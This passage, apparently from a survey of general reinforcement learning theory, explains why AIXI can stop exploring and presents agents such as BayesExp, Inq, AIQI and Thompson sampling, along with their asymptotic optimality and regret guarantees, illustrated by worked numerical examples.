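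Orseau's theorem leaves open whether agents of another kind could do better. Any such agent has to keep exploring, because the environment may change after its last attempt. It also has to explore for an entire effective horizon at a time. Suppose γ = 0.9, staying in a room gives a reward of 0.02 per step, and a corridor of 29 unrewarded steps leads to a door. If the door is open, the agent gets a reward of 1 forever, so walking the corridor is worth 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. An agent that always turns back after 28 steps gets only zero rewards in the corridor, whether or not the door is open. Since the door may open at any time, the agent has to walk the whole corridor repeatedly.

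Lattimore and Hutter prove three negative results that show how hard these demands are to meet. The results concern deterministic policies in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

No such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, for any computable discount function. For example, suppose that γ = 0.9 and that "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. Going down three times in a row lowers the value at the start of those three steps by about 0.14, so a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must stop doing this after some step T. A second environment is identical except that, after T, the third "down" in a row and every later "down" give a reward of 1. Always going down after T now has a value of 0.9² = 0.81, but the policy never goes down three times in a row after T, so it never receives these rewards and its value is at most ½.

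Leike stresses that this result holds only for deterministic policies. A deterministic policy produces a single history in the first environment, so T is a fixed number that the second environment's program can contain. A randomized policy need not have such a T. If it goes down at each step t independently with probability 1/∛t, its gap in the first environment tends to zero, but with probability 1 it goes down three times in a row infinitely often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents a randomized agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded.

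*No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.* A computable environment can run the policy's program and give a reward of 1 only if the agent does something else. The policy then always receives 0 when it could have had 1. Against a randomized policy with two actions, the environment can reward the action that the policy is less likely to take, so the policy receives about ½ at most on average. Lattimore and Hutter note that such an environment is roughly as complex as the policy it is built against, and they expect it to be a problem mainly if the world is adversarial or the environment is itself a learning agent.

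For some discount functions, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for the weights 1/(k(k+1)), under which half of the remaining weight at step t lies in the next t steps. In one environment, "up" always pays ½ and "down" always pays ¼. An agent that explores by going down from step t to step 2t lowers its average value over the first 2t steps by at least 1/64. If it does this infinitely often, its average value never converges to the optimal value. If it eventually stops exploring this way, there is a second environment in which "down" pays 1 after the next such stretch. Going down at every step is then worth at least ⅝, but the agent gets at most ½ because it never completes another stretch.

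With these same weights, the Bayes-optimal agent succeeds in ergodic MDPs, where 1,000 steps of exploration are enough at any age. In a general environment, the exploration the agent needs can grow in proportion to its horizon, so it can take up the same fraction of the horizon however long the horizon is.

With geometric discounting the horizon stays fixed, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal. At step t, the agent starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/t, and the burst lasts log t steps. On average, these bursts take up only about 95 of the first million steps, but they eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. The rest of the time, the agent acts optimally for the first environment on a fixed list that is consistent with its history. The policy isn't computable, but it shows that AIXI's failure under geometric discounting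 comes from how AIXI explores.

### Is stopping a mistake?

A subjective Bayesian, who judges a decision only by the agent's own beliefs and preferences, can reply that the agent has done nothing wrong. After the failure at step 100, it gives action 1 at most one chance in 103 of ever succeeding. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying again has a lower expected value than staying with action 0, so it would go against the agent's own judgement. Asymptotic optimality is a questionable reason to overrule that judgement, because this standard concerns a distant future that matters little to a discounting agent today. Cohen and colleagues write that AIXI's decision to stop "seems like reasonable behavior", given how dangerous endless exploration can be.

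Anyone who gives this reply must give up a common defence of subjective priors, that enough evidence eventually brings people with different priors to agree. Suppose that two agents act separately in ν₂₀₀. One has the prior of Cohen and colleagues and ends up receiving ½ per step. The other gives half its prior weight to ν₂₀₀, tries action 1 soon after step 200 and receives 1 per step from then on. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, and both come to predict their own rewards accurately. But the first agent's prior keeps it from ever seeing the evidence that would change its mind, so it continues to receive ½ less per step than the second forever.

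In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked Cohen why he didn't recommend Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. Cohen answered that one can say little about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, because it all depends on the prior. A designer who accepts the subjective reply must therefore still find a prior that makes the agent explore enough, and Orseau's theorem implies that no prior does so in every computable environment.

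## Agents with exploration added

No prior guarantees enough exploration, so researchers have changed how the agent chooses its actions. Some of the resulting agents explore when they expect to learn something, which requires a way to measure learning.

### Information gain and noise

An agent learns from a percept if the percept changes its posterior. The *information gain* of a stretch of history h′ that follows the history h measures the size of the change:

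IG(h′ | h) = Σ w(ν | hh′) · log₂ [w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h)].

Information gain can be defined as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old ones, which is zero if the weights stay the same. Leike instead defines it as the fall in the entropy of the weights, −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν). The two definitions can differ for a particular percept, but they have the same expected value.

The slot machine from the background section pays out with probability 0.8 in one candidate environment and 0.2 in the other. With equal prior weights, the entropy is 1 bit. After one pull, whether or not it pays out, one environment has weight 0.8 and the other 0.2. The entropy falls to 0.72 bits, an information gain of 0.28 bits. Later pulls provide less information on average, and the expected total gain cannot exceed the initial 1 bit.

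In 2013 Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed an *information-seeking* agent, which ignores reward and follows the policy with the highest expected information gain up to some horizon. Orseau's earlier *entropy-seeking* agent prefers percepts that are hard to predict. In deterministic environments the two agents behave identically, because a percept is hard to predict only if the candidate environments disagree about it.

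The entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents behave differently when there is noise. Suppose the agent can also flip a coin that is fair under every candidate. A flip and the first pull of the slot machine each have an entropy of 1 bit. After one win, the agent predicts another with probability 0.68, so the entropy of the next pull is only 0.90 bits. The entropy-seeking agent now prefers the coin and can keep flipping it forever. The information-seeking agent keeps pulling the arm because it expects to learn nothing from the coin.

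The entropy-seeking agent has a further problem when environments can end. In Leike's example, action α produces percept 0 in one environment and percept 1 in the other, each with probability 0.1, and the environment ends with probability 0.9. Action β produces percept 0 with probability 0.5 in both. The entropy-seeking value is 0.43 for α and 0.5 for β, so the agent chooses β, even though it can only learn which environment it is in by taking α.

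An information-seeking agent learns what would happen under policies it does not follow, which AIXI in general does not, but any reward the information-seeking agent collects is incidental.

### BayesExp

In 2013 Lattimore, in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, combined the information-seeking agent with the Bayes-optimal one. The designer of this agent, BayesExp, fixes a sequence of thresholds ε₁, ε₂, … that falls to zero. At step t, let Hₜ be the effective horizon for the accuracy εₜ. The agent then proceeds as follows:

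1. It computes the highest information gain that any policy can be expected to achieve over the next Hₜ steps.
2. If this exceeds εₜ, the agent follows the information-seeking policy for Hₜ steps.
3. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and returns to the first step.

This rule overcomes the dogmatic prior. In the earlier example, the agent gave a weight of 0.9 to an environment where pressing a button led to hell, so it did nothing and received a reward of 0.2 per step. One press would reveal whether the button leads to hell, an expected information gain of 0.47 bits. With thresholds εₜ = 1/t^(1/4), BayesExp presses the button at step 21. If the prior gives hell a weight of 0.999, the expected gain is only 0.011 bits, and the agent waits for about 59 million steps. The prior can delay the press but no longer prevents it, even if the button really does lead to hell.

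BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if Hₜ/εₜ grows more slowly than t. The total expected information gain is at most the entropy of the prior, and each exploration phase that starts by step t has an expected gain of more than εₜ. The expected number of these phases is therefore at most the entropy divided by εₜ. Each lasts at most Hₜ steps, so the expected number of exploration steps is at most the entropy times Hₜ/εₜ, which grows more slowly than t under this condition.

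Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely environments, so the prior has an entropy of 10 bits, and let γ = 0.9 and εₜ = 1/t^(1/4) again. By step 10,000 the threshold is 0.1 and the horizon is 22 steps, which allows at most 100 exploration phases, or 2,200 steps (22% of the total). By step 100 million the limit is 1,000 phases of 44 steps, or 0.04% of the total. These limits apply to the average over the prior. In a single environment μ the limit can be up to 1/w(μ) times higher, but this factor is constant, so the share of steps spent exploring still tends to zero.

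Outside the exploration phases, the agent has little left to learn from any policy within its horizon. With probability 1, the posterior weight of the true environment μ stays away from zero, so if the predictions of μ and the mixture still differed greatly under some policy, that policy would be informative and the agent would be exploring. The mixture's value estimates are therefore almost correct for every policy, including the best one, so the Bayes-optimal action is good.

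If the thresholds fall slowly enough, geometric discounting and a horizon that grows like √t both satisfy the condition on the horizon. With the discount weights 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows in proportion to t, and no thresholds that fall to zero satisfy the condition. This agrees with Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal for those weights.

BayesExp cannot be strongly optimal either, because it is deterministic. Each time it starts to explore, it gives up reward for a whole effective horizon, so its value can drop sharply no matter how rare exploration becomes.

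A guarantee about the limit also doesn't bound how long the agent takes to get there. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, bound the *sample complexity*, the number of steps at which the agent's value falls short of the best by more than a chosen amount. They prove that carefully combining the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring policy achieves the best possible worst-case bounds in a very general class of history-based environments. The combined algorithm also adapts when the environment is easier than the worst case.

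### Optimistic agents

An agent can also explore without measuring information. In 2015 Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied *optimistic* agents, which act as if the true environment were the most favourable one they have not yet ruled out. UCRL2 does the same for MDPs.

In a finite class of n deterministic environments, the agent chooses the environment with the highest optimal value among those that fit its history, and follows the optimal policy for it. When a percept contradicts the chosen environment, the agent discards that environment and chooses again.

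A short argument limits the number of bad steps. Let k be the effective horizon for an accuracy ε. The true environment always fits the history, so the favourite promises at least as much as the best policy can really obtain. If the next k percepts agree with the favourite, the agent receives everything promised for those steps, and its value is within ε of the best. The gap can therefore exceed ε only if a contradiction occurs within the next k steps. Each contradiction eliminates at least one environment and the true one always survives, so there are at most n−1 contradictions. The gap exceeds ε for at most

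(n−1) · k

steps. For 100 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is 99 × 29 = 2,871 steps. For γ = 0.99 it is 99 × 299 = 29,601.

The bound does not depend on a prior, so a designer cannot weaken it by choosing bad weights. But it grows with the number of environments, whereas the budget of BayesExp grows with the entropy of the prior, which is only about 20 bits for a million equally likely environments.

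The bound also does not account for traps. In the two-arm example with the trap, an optimistic agent pulls the unknown arm immediately, as UCRL2 would. If the arm is bad, this counts as only one error under the bound, although the agent has lost all later reward.

When environments are stochastic, an unlikely percept doesn't refute one, so the agent needs a softer test. It can discard an environment when the probability that environment assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the probability assigned by the best-fitting one. With n environments, the chance of ever discarding the true one is then at most (n−1)z, which is about 1% for n = 100 and z = 0.0001.

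In an infinite class, pure optimism can fail completely. In the last section's example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 from step i onward in environment νᵢ, and never gives a reward in ν∞. If ν∞ is the true environment, then at every step k, νₖ still fits the history and predicts a reward of 1 for action 1 from then on, so the optimistic agent always takes action 1 and receives 0 forever instead of ½. If the class contained only ν₀ to ν₉₉ and ν∞, the agent would rule out ν₀ to ν₉₉ after 100 steps and switch to action 0.

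### Inq

In 2019, Cohen, Catt and Hutter introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, the first policy shown to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Inq usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, but at each step it may explore instead, and it is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* calls a plan for exploring over m steps an *expedition*. For each length m, Inq considers the m-step expedition with the highest expected information gain, both the one that would start now and those that would have started up to m−1 steps ago. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

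ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · (expected information gain) },

where η is a constant. The first term keeps the total probability of exploring at or below 1. There are at most m expeditions of length m to consider, so together they have a probability of at most 1/(m(m+1)), and these numbers sum to 1 over all m.

In the environments ν₀, ν₁, … and ν∞ with γ = 0.9, AIXI never tries action 1 again after a failure at step 100, but Inq does. For Inq, a test at step 101 is worth 0.0014 bits, because ν₁₀₁ is the only surviving environment in which action 1 could already give the better reward. The longer Inq goes without a test, the more such environments there are, and by step 200 a test is worth 0.044 bits. At that point, with η = 1, the one-step expedition alone makes Inq try action 1 with a probability of 4.4% per step. Another failure resets this probability to almost zero, and it then rises again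 towards a lower maximum, so exploration becomes rarer but never stops for good. If the true environment is ν₂₀₀, Inq's first try from step 200 on reveals the better reward.

This is also why the result against deterministic policies doesn't apply to Inq. Its probability of exploring approaches zero but never reaches it, so there is no fixed step after which an environment could place a reward where Inq would never find it.

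The proof that Inq is strongly optimal has four steps:

1. The prior has finite entropy, so the agent can gain only a finite amount of information. If the probability of some expedition stayed above a positive level, the agent would complete it again and again and gain an infinite amount. The probability of every expedition therefore tends to zero.
2. This probability is proportional to the expected information gain once the gain is small. The gain from the best expedition of each length therefore also tends to zero, and so does the gain from every other plan of that length.
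3. The weight of μ stays away from zero. For any fixed m, the mixture must therefore come to predict the results of every m-step plan correctly. If m is the effective horizon, the Bayes-optimal policy is then nearly optimal in μ.
4. The total probability of exploring tends to zero, so Inq follows the Bayes-optimal policy for a whole horizon with a probability close to 1. If it explores with probability 0.001 per step, it completes 29 steps without a distraction 97% of the time.

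BayesExp also relies on there being only a finite amount of information to gain, but it commits to a whole exploration phase at a time. Inq decides again at every step whether to explore, so the possibility of a long expedition barely lowers its value.

The drawback is that long expeditions are extremely rare. In the last section, the agent had to walk 29 steps down a corridor to find out whether a door was open. A 29-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/25,230 per step, and completing it this way takes 29 such draws in a row, with a combined probability below 10⁻¹²⁷. Other expeditions that call for the same actions improve the odds, but the proof doesn't rely on them. The proof also gives no useful estimate of how long Inq needs.

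The theorem requires a true environment with positive prior weight, a prior with finite entropy, and a bounded horizon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter ensure finite entropy by using weights proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)), which favour short programs slightly more than 2^(−K(ν)) does. The horizon has to be bounded because the mixture learns to predict m steps ahead for each fixed m, and a growing horizon might increase faster than the mixture learns. They suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but have not proved it.

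Like every asymptotically optimal policy for all computable environments, Inq is not computable, and its guarantee does not protect it from traps.

### AIQI

AIXI, BayesExp and Inq all maintain a mixture of environments and use it to plan. Many practical algorithms are instead *model-free*, meaning they learn the value of actions directly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, February 2026) introduces Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI). Kim and Lee describe it as the first model-free agent proven to be asymptotically near-optimal in general environments.

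AIQI predicts its own *return*, the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. For each possible action, a Bayesian mixture of predictors assigns a probability to each level. With probability τ, the agent picks an action at random. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected return.

The agent learns its return only after H steps, so AIQI keeps N separate mixtures, with N at least H, and uses each one once every N steps. By the time it uses a mixture again, the return from that mixture's last use is complete and can serve as data.

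The agent needs no planning because its predictions of return already account for how it will act later. If the action chosen at every step is within d of the best, assuming the agent goes on as usual afterwards, discounting limits the total gap to d/(1−γ), or 10d for γ = 0.9. The random actions ensure that the agent also learns to predict its return after actions it would not otherwise take.

The main theorem is that for any ε > 0, one can set H, M, N and τ so that AIQI's value is eventually within ε of the best attainable value, with probability 1. For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the theorem's conditions allow H = 73, N = 117, 2,000 levels of return and a random action once every 2,000 steps. The gap between AIQI's value and the best attainable value need not tend to zero, because τ is fixed and the agent never stops acting at random. Kim and Lee prove the result for geometric discounting and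 extend it to discount functions that fall faster.

The theorem also assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that each mixture contains the true distribution of returns. This distribution depends on AIQI's policy, which depends on the mixtures. An ordinary class of computable predictors isn't guaranteed to contain the true distribution, because AIQI itself may lie outside the class. Kim and Lee refer to a known solution that uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves use it. If the oracle can estimate the environment's probabilities, a class of predictors with access to the oracle contains the true distribution.

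The proof allows for a very long delay. With the settings above and two actions, the agent's random choices produce a given sequence of 45 actions with a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁶². The proof's guarantee therefore applies only once the error in the agent's predictions has fallen to a similarly small value.

Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI's value in the mixture ξ eventually comes within ε of the maximum, so AIQI becomes nearly Bayes-optimal on its own histories. This doesn't conflict with AIXI's failure to explore, because AIQI's histories contain the results of its random actions.

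AIQI can do much worse than AIXI when it learns from another policy's history. Suppose a task takes several steps and gives a reward of 1 if every action is correct. A correct start followed by a mistake gives 0, and an incorrect start gives 0.2. The agent watches a policy that completes only 10% of the tasks it starts correctly. AIQI learns to expect a reward of 0.1 from a correct start, which is less than 0.2, so it chooses the incorrect start. AIXI, if it knows the rules, would plan the whole task and receive 1. Kim and Lee use an environment of this kind to prove that AIQI does not share AIXI's self-optimizing property.

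A computable version of AIQI, which uses context trees, did better than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time in all three environments tested: a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a 4×4 grid. AIQI needs no tree search, so it could take many more steps, up to 100,000 against 10,000. With much more computation, MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance. The tested version of AIQI departed from the theorem's settings, with only 9 or 13 levels of return and an exploration rate that started near 1 and then declined.

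### Experiments in gridworlds

In 2017 Aslanides and colleagues reported that no one had yet studied AIXI and the related agents in experiments. They tested the agents in *gridworlds*, where the agent moves from cell to cell on a square board and sees only part of it. They presented the results as qualitative illustrations of how the policies behave and compare, and published the code.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter used the same software, Aslanides's AIXIjs, to compare Inq with BayesExp and posterior sampling. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. In the tests, one cell contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Following the conventions of the 2017 experiments, Cohen, Catt and Hutter averaged over 50 runs, set γ to 0.99, and let the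 agents plan six steps ahead with 600 simulated futures per decision.

On a 10×10 grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On a 20×20 grid, Inq and BayesExp again performed similarly, and both did better than posterior sampling. Cohen, Catt and Hutter attribute the difference to the short planning horizon. When posterior sampling draws an environment in which the dispenser is more than six steps away, it finds no reward within its planning horizon and moves at random, while Inq and BayesExp always have an incentive to visit new cells.

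Grid size matters for this explanation. From a corner, an agent can reach 28 cells within six moves, including its own, which is 28% of the small grid but only 7% of the large one. With γ = 0.99, the first six steps carry less than 6% of the discounted weight, so an agent that planned for its full effective horizon would walk to distant dispensers too. The poor result for posterior sampling therefore reflects the approximation more than the agent in the theorem.

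The tests also leave out the difficulties that make the theorems hard to prove, such as a dispenser that starts working only after the agent has given up on it. If the agent knows everything except the dispenser's location, the 20×20 grid gives a class of 400 environments, or 8.6 bits of uncertainty. Good exploration amounts to visiting new cells. The experiments found no clear difference between Inq and BayesExp, but strong optimality gives Inq an advantage only in the limit, so one would not expect to see it in a short run on a small board.

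## Thompson sampling and sublinear regret

BayesExp and Inq explore when they expect to learn enough from it. Posterior sampling, usually called Thompson sampling in general environments, doesn't need to estimate how much it will learn, because it explores by acting on a random guess about the environment. In the finite MDPs discussed earlier, the agent drew a new guess whenever the environment was reset. A general environment has no resets, so the designer has to decide how long the agent should act on each guess.

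### Drawing an environment and committing to it

The version that Leike and colleagues analyse uses a sequence of thresholds ε₁, ε₂, … that falls to zero. At step t, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It draws one environment ρ at random from its posterior.
2. It follows the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon, Hₜ(εₜ) steps.
3. It updates the posterior with everything it has seen and returns to the first step.

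In 2000, Malcolm Strens suggested that an agent in an MDP should keep each sampled model for about as long as it needs to plan ahead. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed Thompson sampling for general environments in 2010, sampling a new model at every step. They proved that its action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy, but only for finite classes of environments and under two strong technical assumptions.

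Keeping each sampled environment for a whole horizon helps the agent explore distant places. Suppose a door at the end of a 29-step corridor is open with posterior probability 10%, and walking there is worthwhile only if it is open. An agent that resamples at every step walks the whole corridor without turning back with probability 10⁻²⁹. An agent that keeps each sample for a horizon longer than the corridor reaches the door with probability 10% per sample.

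Thompson sampling also overcomes the dogmatic prior. In the button example, the environment that rewards pressing has a weight of 0.1, so the agent samples that environment once in ten draws on average and then presses the button. If the prior gives hell a weight of 0.999, the agent idles through 999 draws on average. With γ = 0.9 and thresholds εₜ = 1/t^(1/4), these draws take roughly 22,000 steps, compared with 59 million for BayesExp. However, the agent presses the button just as soon if it does lead to hell.

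### Optimality in mean

Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class of environments and any discount function. BayesExp's guarantee, by contrast, requires the horizon to grow more slowly than time. Since the gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value always lies between 0 and 1, the theorem also implies that the probability of a gap larger than any fixed amount, such as 0.01, tends to zero.

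Leike explains the idea by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three groups. The following bandit example includes the true environment and one environment from each group. All rewards are deterministic.

| Environment | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C | Arm pulled if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True environment μ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | B |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | B |
| Overestimating | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | C |
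| Underestimating | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A |

If the agent draws the good environment, it is wrong about arm C but still pulls the best arm. If it draws the overestimating one, it pulls arm C expecting a reward of 1 but receives 0.2, so it discards that environment.

The underestimating environment is more of a problem. An agent that draws it pulls arm A and receives 0.5, as every candidate predicted, so the agent learns nothing. It discovers the mistake only when it draws μ or the good environment. It then pulls arm B and receives 0.8, which rules out the underestimating environment because that environment predicted 0.2.

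The true environment keeps enough posterior weight that the agent eventually draws it. In a deterministic class its weight never falls, so with a prior weight of 1% the agent draws it at least once in 100 draws on average. A Bayes-optimal agent has no such guarantee. With γ = 0.9, if it gives the underestimating environment a weight of 97% and the others 1% each, it pulls arm A forever.

In random environments, an unlucky reward can make a good environment look bad, and it is harder to say how much the agent learns from a bad policy. The full proof therefore takes another route:

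1. The posterior weights converge, so from some point on they hardly change between one draw and the next.
2. The agent learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. All environments that still have substantial weight must therefore make nearly the same predictions about what will happen under Thompson sampling.
3. Thompson sampling follows the optimal policy of each of these environments with a probability that stays above some positive level. If two of the environments disagreed strongly about the results of one of these policies, they would also disagree about Thompson sampling. They must therefore nearly agree about each of these policies.
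4. Let ρ be the environment drawn. The best policy for μ has nearly the same value in ρ as in μ. The best policy for ρ is at least as good in ρ, and it too has nearly the same value in μ. The agent is therefore following a policy that is nearly optimal in μ.

The third step also means that the agent may never learn what happens under some policies, because it tries only those that are optimal in some environment it considers possible. BayesExp's information-seeking phases, by contrast, explore everything, including regions the agent already knows to be poor. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, consider that much exploration unnecessary for an agent whose goal is reward.

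Exploring only through policies that might be optimal can be inefficient. Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2017 that in some bandits with related arms, the most efficient way to explore is to take actions that are clearly not the best. Suppose that one of 100 arms gives a reward of 1, the others give nothing, and an extra action gives nothing but reveals which arm is good. Taking the extra action once forgoes a reward of 1 and identifies the good arm. Thompson sampling and optimistic agents never take it, because in every candidate environment some arm gives more reward. Even if Thompson sampling draws a new environment after every pull, it tries about 50 wrong arms on average.

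### Why the mistakes never stop

Convergence in mean still allows infinitely many mistakes of a fixed size. Leike proves this with a class of deterministic environments ν∞, ν₁, ν₂, … and geometric discounting. The agent starts in a room where action β always gives a reward of ½. Action α leads out of the room. One step outside, the agent can turn back with β, which means one step without reward, or go on with α. In ν∞, going on never leads to a better reward and means at least two steps without reward. In νₖ, a path to a better reward opens after step k.

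Suppose ν∞ is the true environment. The agent can rule out νₖ only by taking α twice after step k. Until it does, νₖ keeps at least its prior weight, so the agent will eventually draw it or another environment with an open path. After each failed attempt, infinitely many environments remain in which the path opens later. The agent therefore leaves the room infinitely often with probability 1.

On each excursion, once the agent is one step outside, the best policy in ν∞ is to turn back, which has value γ/2. But the agent is committed to an environment in which going on is better, so it takes α again, and its value is at most γ²/2. For γ = 0.9, these values are 0.45 and 0.405, so the gap is at least 0.045 on every such excursion, no matter how late it occurs. Thompson sampling is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal.

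The expected gap can still tend to zero because the excursions become rarer. For example, suppose ν∞ has prior weight ½ and each νₖ has prior weight 1/(2k(k+1)). If the last attempt was at step 100, a draw at step 200 has about a 0.5% chance of picking an environment whose path should have opened in between. If the last attempt was at step 10,000, the chance at step 20,000 is about 0.005%.

Leike expects that an agent could achieve strong asymptotic optimality by resampling at every step, given strong assumptions about the discount function, but notes that this would be very inefficient in practice. The agent would also have to get down long corridors without committing to one sampled environment. His thesis leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal.

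### Recoverable environments

Asymptotic optimality ignores past losses, whereas regret counts them, so a link between the two needs an assumption that the effects of early mistakes fade. Leike's assumption is *recoverability*. An environment μ is recoverable if

sup over π of | E[V\*(μ, h) | π\*, μ] − E[V\*(μ, h) | π, μ] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where h is the history before step t and π\* is the optimal policy for μ.

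The first term is the value available at step t to an agent that has always acted optimally. The second is the value available to an agent that has followed some other policy π and switches to π\* at step t. Taking the supremum means using the most damaging π for each t. In heaven and hell, the difference is 1 forever. In a bandit it is always 0, because earlier pulls do not affect the arms' reward distributions.

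Between these extremes, whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount function. Consider a town of two-way streets with a reward of 1 per step at only one address. An agent that has wandered ten steps away can always return, but it misses ten rewards on the way. With γ = 0.9, those ten steps carry 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the remaining discounted weight, whether the agent sets out at step 100 or at step one million. The town is therefore not recoverable under geometric discounting. To be recoverable, it would have to provide ever faster ways back as time passes.

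If the horizon grows, the same ten steps matter less over time. Leike suggests the discount weights γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, under which the total weight from step t onwards is about 2e^(−√t). The ten steps then account for about 39% of the remaining weight at step 100, 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million. With any discount function whose effective horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating POMDP with finitely many states is recoverable. The agent can make mistakes that take a long time to undo, as long as some policy leads back from them.

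### From vanishing gaps to sublinear regret

The main theorem on regret has three conditions on the discount function. Every weight γₜ must be positive, the weights must never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than t. If μ is recoverable and a policy π is asymptotically optimal in mean in μ, then

Rₘ(π, μ)/m → 0 as m → ∞.

Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class, so Leike and colleagues conclude that every countable class of recoverable environments is learnable.

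To see why, compare π with the policy that has the highest expected total reward over the first m steps, and let dₖ be that policy's expected reward at step k minus π's. The regret is d₁ + … + dₘ.

1. By recoverability, at a late step t the best value still attainable is on average almost the same for both policies, although they have different histories.
2. The value of π is close to that best value on average, and the other policy cannot exceed it by more than a vanishing amount. From some step t₀ onwards, the other policy's expected discounted future reward is therefore less than ε above that of π.
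3. Regret doesn't discount rewards, so the proof rebuilds the plain sum from the discounted ones. For γ = 0.9, ten times the discounted sum from t₀ plus one times the discounted sum from each later step gives every dₖ a total weight of exactly 1. Each discounted sum is less than ε, so the plain sum grows by at most about ε per step.

The discounted sums also run past step m, which requires a correction. The result is

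Rₘ ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1+ε)/(1−ε)) · Hₘ(ε).

After dividing by m, the first term goes to zero as m grows, and so does the last, because the horizon grows more slowly than m. The regret per step is therefore at most ε in the limit, for every ε > 0.

The theorem can fail without the conditions on discounting. The agent has no reason to avoid losses on steps with zero weight. If the horizon grows in proportion to t, the agent can keep exploring for a fixed share of the elapsed time. The horizon should therefore grow more slowly than t, but it should still grow so that ordinary environments are recoverable. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, the 95% horizon is about 600 steps at step 10,000 and about 6,000 at step one million, or 6% and 0.6% of the elapsed time.

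Recoverability matters even for an agent that knows μ, because a discounting agent can knowingly choose a path that leads to linear regret, as in the background section. If the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets the same conditions, the optimal discounted policy has sublinear regret.

The converse of the theorem is false. The earlier policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses only 20 units of reward in a million steps, but it is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

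### No rate

The regret bound depends on t₀, the step after which the agent's expected losses stay small, but the theorem gives no way to calculate t₀. It therefore shows only that the regret per step of Thompson sampling in a general class eventually falls below any given level. In finite MDPs, by contrast, one can bound the regret of UCRL2 or posterior sampling after a million steps by inserting the numbers of states and actions.

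Leike and colleagues think a rate is probably impossible for classes this large. One reason is that the true environment may have very little prior weight. If its weight is one in a million and the agent can recognize it only by following the policy that is optimal for it, the agent may need about a million draws, or 29 million steps with a horizon of 29, before it gets any useful evidence. A countable class always contains environments with even less weight.

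Asymptotic results also do not depend on what an agent does in any finite initial period. An agent could do nothing for a billion steps before starting Thompson sampling, and in a recoverable environment its regret would still be sublinear. Leike remarks that an agent that is optimal in this sense can be arbitrarily lazy. He regards precise finite-time guarantees as a better goal, but they would need further assumptions.

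### A bandit where exploration costs more than it gains

Leike gives an example in which Thompson sampling performs much worse than the Bayes-optimal agent for a long time. There are n + 1 arms and n equally likely environments. Arm 1 always pays 1−ε. In environment i, arm i + 1 pays 1 and the remaining arms pay 0.

Let n = 100 and ε = 0.01. Arm 1 pays 0.99, and one of the other hundred arms pays 1. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 never looks for the better arm, because its first try would almost certainly earn 0 and finding the arm would gain it at most 0.01 per step. Its regret over 100 steps is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

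Thompson sampling never pulls arm 1, because arm 1 is not the best in any environment. It draws an environment, pulls the best arm in that environment and usually receives 0. If it draws again after every pull, it tries 49.5 wrong arms on average before finding the right one. Its regret over the same 100 steps is therefore about 50.

This count favours Thompson sampling, because the version in the theorem keeps each guess for a whole horizon. With a fixed horizon of 29 steps, that version would pull each wrong arm 29 times and lose about 1,400 in total before settling on the best arm.

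In the long run, Thompson sampling has lower regret than the Bayes-optimal agent. Its regret stops growing once it has found the best arm, while the Bayes-optimal agent's grows by 0.01 at every step. Thompson sampling is ahead after about 5,000 steps if it resamples after every pull, and after about 144,000 if it resamples once per 29-step horizon. A Bayes-optimal agent that weighted m steps equally would also start searching once m exceeded about 5,000, so the first agent stays on arm 1 because of discounting.

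Thompson sampling's short-run behaviour also depends on the prior. The class of environments that AIXI uses contains its own mixture ξ. A designer can give ξ a prior weight of 99%, and Bayes' rule will not change this weight, because ξ assigns the same probabilities as the whole mixture. The agent then draws ξ 99% of the time and acts Bayes-optimally for the next horizon. It is still asymptotically optimal in mean, but it explores very little at first.

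### When the environment contains other learners

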